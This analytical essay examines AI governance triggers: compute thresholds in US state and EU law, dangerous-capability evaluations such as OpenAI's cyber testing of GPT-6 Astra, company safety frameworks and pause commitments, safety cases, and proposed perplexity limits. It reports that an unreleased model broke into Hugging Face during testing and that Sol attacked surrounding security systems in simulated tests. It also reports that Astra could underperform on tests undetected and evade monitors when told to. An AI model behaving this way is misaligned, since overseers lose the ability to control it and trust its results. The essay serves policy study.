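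Training compute matters less in these laws than their definitions suggest, because most of the burden depends on the developer's revenue, which doesn't measure what a model can do. In New York, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has to publish little more than its contact details and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A company with $5 billion in revenue and an identical model must also have and follow a full safety framework. The larger company faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while the act's main penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers.

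The EU has no such division. The same start-up would have to carry out the full set of evaluations and risk assessments, unless it persuaded the Commission that its model didn't pose systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if it finds the model capable enough, a power the state laws don't give anyone.

### Why lawmakers use compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to pick out general-purpose models for scrutiny. One advantage, which Belfield also stresses, is that developers know the figure before training begins. A developer planning a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens can calculate that training will take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. New York's definition makes use of this by covering developers that have started training and intend to exceed the threshold, although they don't have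 to publish a report on the model until they release it.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, because compute costs money. At the rate implied by Meta's figures, 10²⁵ operations take about 8 million hours on an H100. If an hour costs $2, a run of that size costs about $16 million and one of 10²⁶ costs about $160 million. A university laboratory or a small firm is unlikely to spend that much by accident. Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used, at least in principle, since a company that rents out processors knows how much its customers use without seeing their data or methods.

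Scaling laws connect training compute with danger. They describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers increase compute along with data and parameters. Errors fall fairly smoothly, but useful abilities improve less evenly, so compute can help regulators choose which models to test but can't predict the results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Even if they are correct, regulators would still have reason to worry about sudden changes, because a nearly correct recipe for a pathogen may be harmless while a correct one is dangerous.

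### The objection that compute is not risk

When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks. A model trained on an enormous amount of weather data might be no danger to anyone, while a small model trained on dangerous biological data might be. (A year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold.)

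Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use it only for the first of two stages, before any tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto, adds that start-ups would be worse off without the first stage, because every developer would then have to pay to test every new model.

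Like any filter, this addresses the complaint about needless cases better than the one about missed cases. A small model trained to help design pathogens would never reach the second stage. Anthropic, in endorsing SB 53, called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature likewise found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. Better algorithms and heavier use of computation after training both make that more likely.

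The state laws mostly use compute only as a filter. None of them bans a model or prescribes a particular safeguard because of how much compute went into it. In New York, compute and revenue determine which developers must write a framework. The framework has to describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the precautions it takes in light of its assessments. The state therefore has a firm rule for who is covered, but it has delegated most of what follows to the developer, which runs the assessments and chooses the thresholds.

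The threshold also has no exemption for models shown to be harmless. If a company's assessments show that its model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is harmless, the company must still file the reports. That may not matter much to a start-up that only has to publish a page of basic information, but it matters more to a large company in Illinois that has to pay for audits.

The EU uses its compute threshold as somewhat more than a filter. The duties to evaluate a model, assess its risks and reduce any risks found fit Heim and Koessler's scheme. But the duty to protect the model from theft and tampering applies before anyone has shown that it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary, and the EU partly meets this condition by letting developers contest a model's classification. Early protection also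 makes practical sense, because improving security later can't recover a model that thieves have already copied.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10²⁵

In October 2026, an argument began over where Congress should set the threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico had obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which a company spokesperson said contained "sensible policies". David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked what appears to be the same draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post, in which he asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in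 most of Silicon Valley".

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. It puts the training compute of leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that smaller companies would struggle to pay for compliance while the best-funded laboratories could easily afford it, so the rule might protect established companies from competitors.

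He is right that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier, since Llama 3.1 405B passed it by a wide margin in 2024. The cost estimate above also supports him, as many well-funded start-ups could afford a $16 million training run and the price of computation keeps falling. The claim about most of Silicon Valley is harder to accept, because most companies that build AI products use or adapt models that others trained. Whether the bill would apply to them depends mainly on how it treats modifications. The factor of a hundred is also uncertain, since leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

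A low threshold matters less if crossing it has mild consequences. According to TechSpot, the government would block a model under the draft only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A start-up could cross 10²⁵ and still release a harmless model, but it might have to pay for an assessment first, and the assessment wouldn't cost less for a smaller company. A $2 million assessment would add 12.5 percent to the cost of a $16 million training run, but only 0.2 percent to that of a $1 billion run.

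Lawmakers could keep the low threshold but require only a simple notification from most companies above it, and reserve the expensive duties for companies with large revenues. They would then learn about more models without imposing a full assessment on every start-up. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, sets a higher threshold instead. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the draft matches California's definition, so it would not cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, no matter who built it.

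### Checking the reported figures

Applying a threshold also requires knowing how much compute a training run used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that governments rely on developers' self-reported figures. None has set up an independent technical way to check those figures or whether a developer has disclosed all its large training runs.

New York's law doesn't require developers to include training compute in the report they must publish with a new model. A company that concludes it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below the law's threshold, files nothing, and no official sees the calculation. The new state office could use its rulemaking powers to request such information, but it would first have to know which companies to ask. The EU can get this information more easily because its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training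 compute, even below 10²⁵ operations, and to show the documentation to the AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the California law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check what companies say about risk. Those checks concern companies the law already covers, so they don't help much when a company wrongly decides that it isn't covered.

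The most practical check is to look at the records of companies that rent out computing power, which already track processor types and hours for billing. An auditor could convert the hours into operations and compare the result with the developer's claim. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the records show 80 million H100-hours. If the processors ran at 40 percent of full speed, the true total was about 1.14 × 10²⁶ and the developer should have reported the model. At 30 percent, the total was about 8.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the reporting threshold. The records alone couldn't settle whether the developer should have reported the model, but they would justify asking for more evidence, such as logs of how efficiently the processors ran. An auditor could easily use the records to detect a developer that had understated its compute by a factor of ten.

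Billing records don't cover companies that train in their own data centers, as several of the largest developers do, and if a training run is split among several providers, none of them sees all of it. Electricity use can reveal a large data center, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. In cooperative settings, software that classifies computing jobs by their use of power, memory and networks has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic tests against people trying to disguise their work.

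Counting operations inside the processor would be more direct. H100s already contain counters that do this, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner with access to the low-level software might be able to alter the readings. Tamper-resistant meters would need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new processors to be in use. If work began at the end of 2026, regulators couldn't rely on such meters until about mid-2032 at the earliest.

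## Obligations triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities

A compute threshold identifies models that deserve closer examination, and a rule can also depend on the results of that examination. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause a specified severe harm, such as a biological attack, or give serious help to someone attempting it. Each evaluation concerns one danger, unlike an overall measure such as perplexity (how well a model predicts text). AI companies wrote the first rules of this type into their own safety frameworks, which still contain most of the detail.

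These rules link a danger to an obligation in five steps. The company describes a threat, meaning who might do what with a model. It then defines a threshold, the ability that would make the threat serious. Evaluators test how close a model comes to having that ability. Someone then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and if it has, the company applies the safeguards it promised.

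Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the threat that people with little training will make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The safeguards include programs that screen requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and protection against theft. No test measures significant help directly. If evaluators found that students completed 30 percent more laboratory tasks with the model than without it, someone would still have to decide whether that increase was significant.

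### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went through all five steps with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for a Critical model.

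A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the threat of criminals using such a model and the threat of the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorized.

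OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it had rated High. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, lists the scores:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 100% | 78.5% |
| The same for flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
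| The same, within four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Astra's training data might have included solutions to the older problems, which makes its perfect score less informative. OpenAI therefore built the second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra's score fell to 39 percent, but that was 3.4 times Sol's score, compared with 1.3 times on the older problems. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

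These scores could not show whether Astra met OpenAI's written description of a Critical model. OpenAI names no score for that level, and the comparison with Sol shows only how much Astra had improved. Security experts therefore had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge that the skill would carry over to others. That seems the right way to err, since the alternative was to wait for more successful attacks.

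OpenAI acted before that judgement. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new requirements. It announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later.

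The formal finding changed little because most of the safeguards were already in place. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development but had not halted all of it. Whether that satisfied the 2025 framework depends on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, both of which outsiders would have trouble establishing.

The safeguards also had to be tested. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added programs that screen conversations, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task. It initially limited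 the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses fixing their own systems.

A safeguard that depends on a capability estimate fails if the estimate is too low. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which takes about 20 percent more computation. The new requirement is still indexed to capability, but it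 begins at a lower level.

### Why absence is harder to show

A single working attack proves that a model can produce one, but if a model produces none in testing, it may lack the ability, it may have failed by chance, or the evaluators may not have known how to elicit its full ability.

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose evaluators give a model 20 targets and it breaks into none of them. A model that succeeds against one target in ten would still fail all 20 about 12 percent of the time. The result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 14 percent. Failing against all of 100 targets would lower that limit to about 3 percent, but an attacker with thousands of possible targets might be satisfied with a 1 percent success rate. The calculation also assumes that the test targets resemble the real ones.

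Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, is harder. Evaluators can give the model tools, let it reason at length, remove its tendency to refuse, or let it try many times and keep the best answer. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but real attempts are not fully independent. If every task in the program-analysis test had been equally hard for Sol, its first-attempt score of 55.9 percent would have risen to about 96 percent within four attempts. It rose to only 68.7 percent, so Sol must have kept failing many of the same tasks. A better method or tool would have helped more on those tasks than additional attempts.

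Companies sometimes neglect even basic testing techniques. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had not used repeated attempts or step-by-step reasoning, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay improved them. The policy in force at the time allowed three months between rounds, and Anthropic lengthened this to six. Stricter schedules can therefore produce worse evidence if evaluators run out of time to try good methods.

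A safety margin allows for what testers miss and for gains made after the test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set its margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company had to test again whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and its tests were meant to identify models that would become dangerous with six times as much effective compute. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

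In the same review, Anthropic found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates. To apply a sixfold buffer, evaluators must know how a model's abilities will grow with compute, which is much of what they are trying to find out.

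Companies can instead act as if a model has crossed the threshold whenever they cannot show that it hasn't. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This approach handles uncertainty better, but triggers obligations needlessly more often as models approach a threshold. It can still fail if a model deliberately does badly on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when evaluators told it to.

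### What the three frameworks require

The main company frameworks share the five steps but differ in which dangers they cover and who makes the decision.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, potential for sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some domains |
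| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| What follows | Planned safeguards for each threshold, plus regular risk reports | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security and deployment safeguards, and an approved safety case before broad release |

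Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so abilities like Astra's would cross one of its four thresholds only if they also contributed to a listed danger, such as sabotage. Anthropic could still restrict such a model, but outsiders can't tell from its framework when it would.

The two companies also define dangerous progress in AI research differently. One of Anthropic's tests is met if progress, plausibly because of AI, reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. For example, if compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes an AI system that can produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain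 that pace for several months. A doubling could therefore meet Anthropic's test but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

Anthropic's wording was more precise, but it still needed to be clarified twice. In April 2026, the company said that it meant double the progress, not double researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant. Anthropic reasoned that, in that case, other factors might keep offsetting the gains from AI.

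Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" for this purpose, and the company added the tracked levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the new levels an improvement but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 text for generally not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. A promise to reduce a risk sufficiently is weak if the company can accept 60 percent confidence in one case and demand 99 percent in another.

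OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers whose models pose systemic risk must write a safety framework covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable tiers of risk based at least partly on capability, including one that their models haven't reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. They must also leave a safety margin for the limitations of their tests and safeguards, and hold a model back if its risks are unacceptable. Independent evaluators normally take part in the assessment.

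The Code therefore covers cyberattacks even where a company's own framework has no threshold for them. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to deal with legal requirements that go beyond its policy. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the EU and Californian requirements. But under the Code, developers propose where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, so European officials mostly review thresholds that companies have set.

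### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A company or regulator can require a safety case before a model goes ahead, instead of requiring safeguards once a test finds a danger. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development and deployment. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments.

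Under an ordinary capability threshold, a developer can carry on unless evaluators show that its model is dangerous, so it benefits when poor testing leaves the evidence inconclusive. If the developer needs a safety case, the same poor testing hurts it, because it has to stop until it can show that the model is safe enough.

The simplest safety case argues that a model can't do the harmful thing. Once it can, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't attempt it. OpenAI could no longer make the first argument about Astra for serious cyberattacks, so it relied on the other two and had some evidence for both. In simulated tests without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol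 to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. A safety case that relied on those monitors would have to address that finding.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexities that make it hard to match the rigor of aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

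Reviewing a model before staff use is sensible because a model can do damage inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But a safety case only shifts the burden of proof if somebody can reject it. In aviation, a regulator can do so, whereas OpenAI reviews its own safety case. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, where an internal body must approve the safety case before broad deployment. Internal reviewers may be expert and conscientious, but they work for a company that loses money when they reject a safety case. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make safety cases and whether those cases are adequate.

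### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the requirement to meet this commitment regardless of what competitors did.

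The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development in detail and publish risk reports. It doesn't promise that these measures will achieve the level of safety it recommends.

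Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid.

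Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals add 2. If the careful developer pauses, the total risk falls unless its absence leads the rivals to add at least 1 point more. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its presence at the frontier reduces the danger from the rest of the industry by more than its own models add. That may be true, but Anthropic has an interest in believing it. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

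Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay, both for models that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

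The change fits ARI's complaint that the leading developers have weakened their own safety commitments. OpenAI also allowed for competition when it updated its framework in 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies and provisions for updates in twelve.

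Anthropic had previously changed its requirements when it was close to a threshold. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal the model hardly affected the relevant risks. Eight days after the change, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The February 2026 rewrite came two weeks after the company said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold. From the timing alone, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting its requirements or avoiding them, since people also learn most about a requirement when they are about to apply it.

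Some revisions have strengthened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each change. A trigger that a company can rewrite still has some value, because the company has to explain its changes in public. But it can't be relied on to stop a company that has come to believe stopping is a mistake, which is when a promise to pause would matter most.

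California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company that ignores its own threshold may be breaking the law. But the company can still change the threshold if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Anthropic's new policy relies more on an overall judgement of risk. In its risk reports, due every three to six months, the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers that remain after safeguards. This raises the question of whether duties should depend directly on risk rather than on capability.

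A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given severity, while a capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do without safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using the first to work out the second. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to cause an epidemic with a model's help, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of success without it, and a successful attempt would kill 100,000 people. Expected deaths without the model are 100 a year. If society will accept at most 10 more, the model may raise each person's chance of success by no more than one in ten million:

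10 / (1,000 × 100,000) = 10⁻⁷.

Evaluators could then look for the level of laboratory help that would produce such an increase, and make that level the capability threshold.

The calculation shows that a risk threshold accounts for safeguards and for the number of people who would try to get the model's help, while a fixed capability threshold does not. If safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, the model could be about 100 times as helpful before it exceeded the same risk limit. If 10,000 people would try instead of 1,000, it could be only a tenth as helpful.

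It also shows why companies don't base their decisions mainly on risk estimates. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, and no experiment can detect an increase of one in ten million. This makes risk estimates easier to manipulate than test results. A company that wants to release a model can get a tenfold lower estimate by assuming fewer attackers, and no critic could prove it wrong.

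The companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but don't tie them to explicit limits on risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't limit its probability. Anthropic's thresholds also refer to catastrophic damage without specifying an acceptable probability. Two experts who agree about what a model can do could therefore disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold if one accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and the other doesn't.

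## Limits set on one overall measure of capability

Each threshold in company frameworks concerns a danger that somebody anticipated. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on superintelligence's general ability relative to people's. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

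Altman and Brockman didn't set the rule's first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did suggest perplexity as an index. It measures how well a model predicts text, and they call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

The idea of limiting how well a model predicts text came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a modern model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers' other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. If he is right, a limit on prediction could hold back a model with dangerous skills that nobody had thought to test for. Developers would commit not to pass the limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding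 and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all *N* tokens in a test:

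perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

For those two tokens, the average loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. An average loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 2.72 equally likely options. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of 2.46. Lower figures mean better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a loss that developers agreed not to go below.

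The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that the models began resolving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

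*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki predicting more transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent pace, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

Pachocki's uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone choosing the limit. Developers can often forecast a model's loss, but nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its figures. Some text is also impossible to predict, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Lowering it from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 40 percent of the remaining avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.65, but only about 7 percent if the minimum were 0.40.

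### Making scores comparable

Companies can compare two models' perplexities only if both models predict the same text, because routine computer code, for example, is easier to predict than a novel. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models might do better on it because developers now train them more on code. Ivanov offers some reassurance in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, where he found that publicly downloadable models' scores on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture strongly correlated, although scores on individual datasets agreed less well.

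The companies also have to allow for differences in tokenization, the way a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The one that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token and a perplexity of 2.46, while the one that splits it into 1,250 has an average loss of 0.72 and a perplexity of 2.05. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear much closer to any shared limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

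Contamination is harder to rule out. A model trained on the test text can predict it from memory, which makes the loss misleadingly low. OpenAI keeps its test code out of training, but the code is private, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement and other companies can't run the same test on their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test. The third party would have to keep developers from training on the text, or replace it often.

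### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows loss falling over time at both companies. Each company used its own code, so readers can compare how fast the two curves fall but can't tell which company has the lower loss. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

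One is that it ignores everything a model learns after pre-training. Kaplan compared loss with an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

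Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

These examples come from a period when pre-training was improving slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3. A limit would therefore restrict developers more now than it would have in 2024.

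Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would restrict downloadable models. For 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on a public capability index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. The first rate is about 52 percent of the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

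If that held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not, because the developers in his sample were free to improve pre-training, and a company that couldn't would probably spend more on everything else. Kaplan is right that perplexity alone is an inadequate index, but Pachocki had already proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pre-training as a challenge.

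Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be highly capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that occur.

A developer could use a subtler trick and train a model to give 5 percent of its probability to a nonsense token that never occurs. Each correct token would get only 95 percent of the probability it would otherwise have had, which would raise the loss by about 0.05. At the recent pace, that would hide about four months of progress. The developer could block the nonsense token whenever it used the model.

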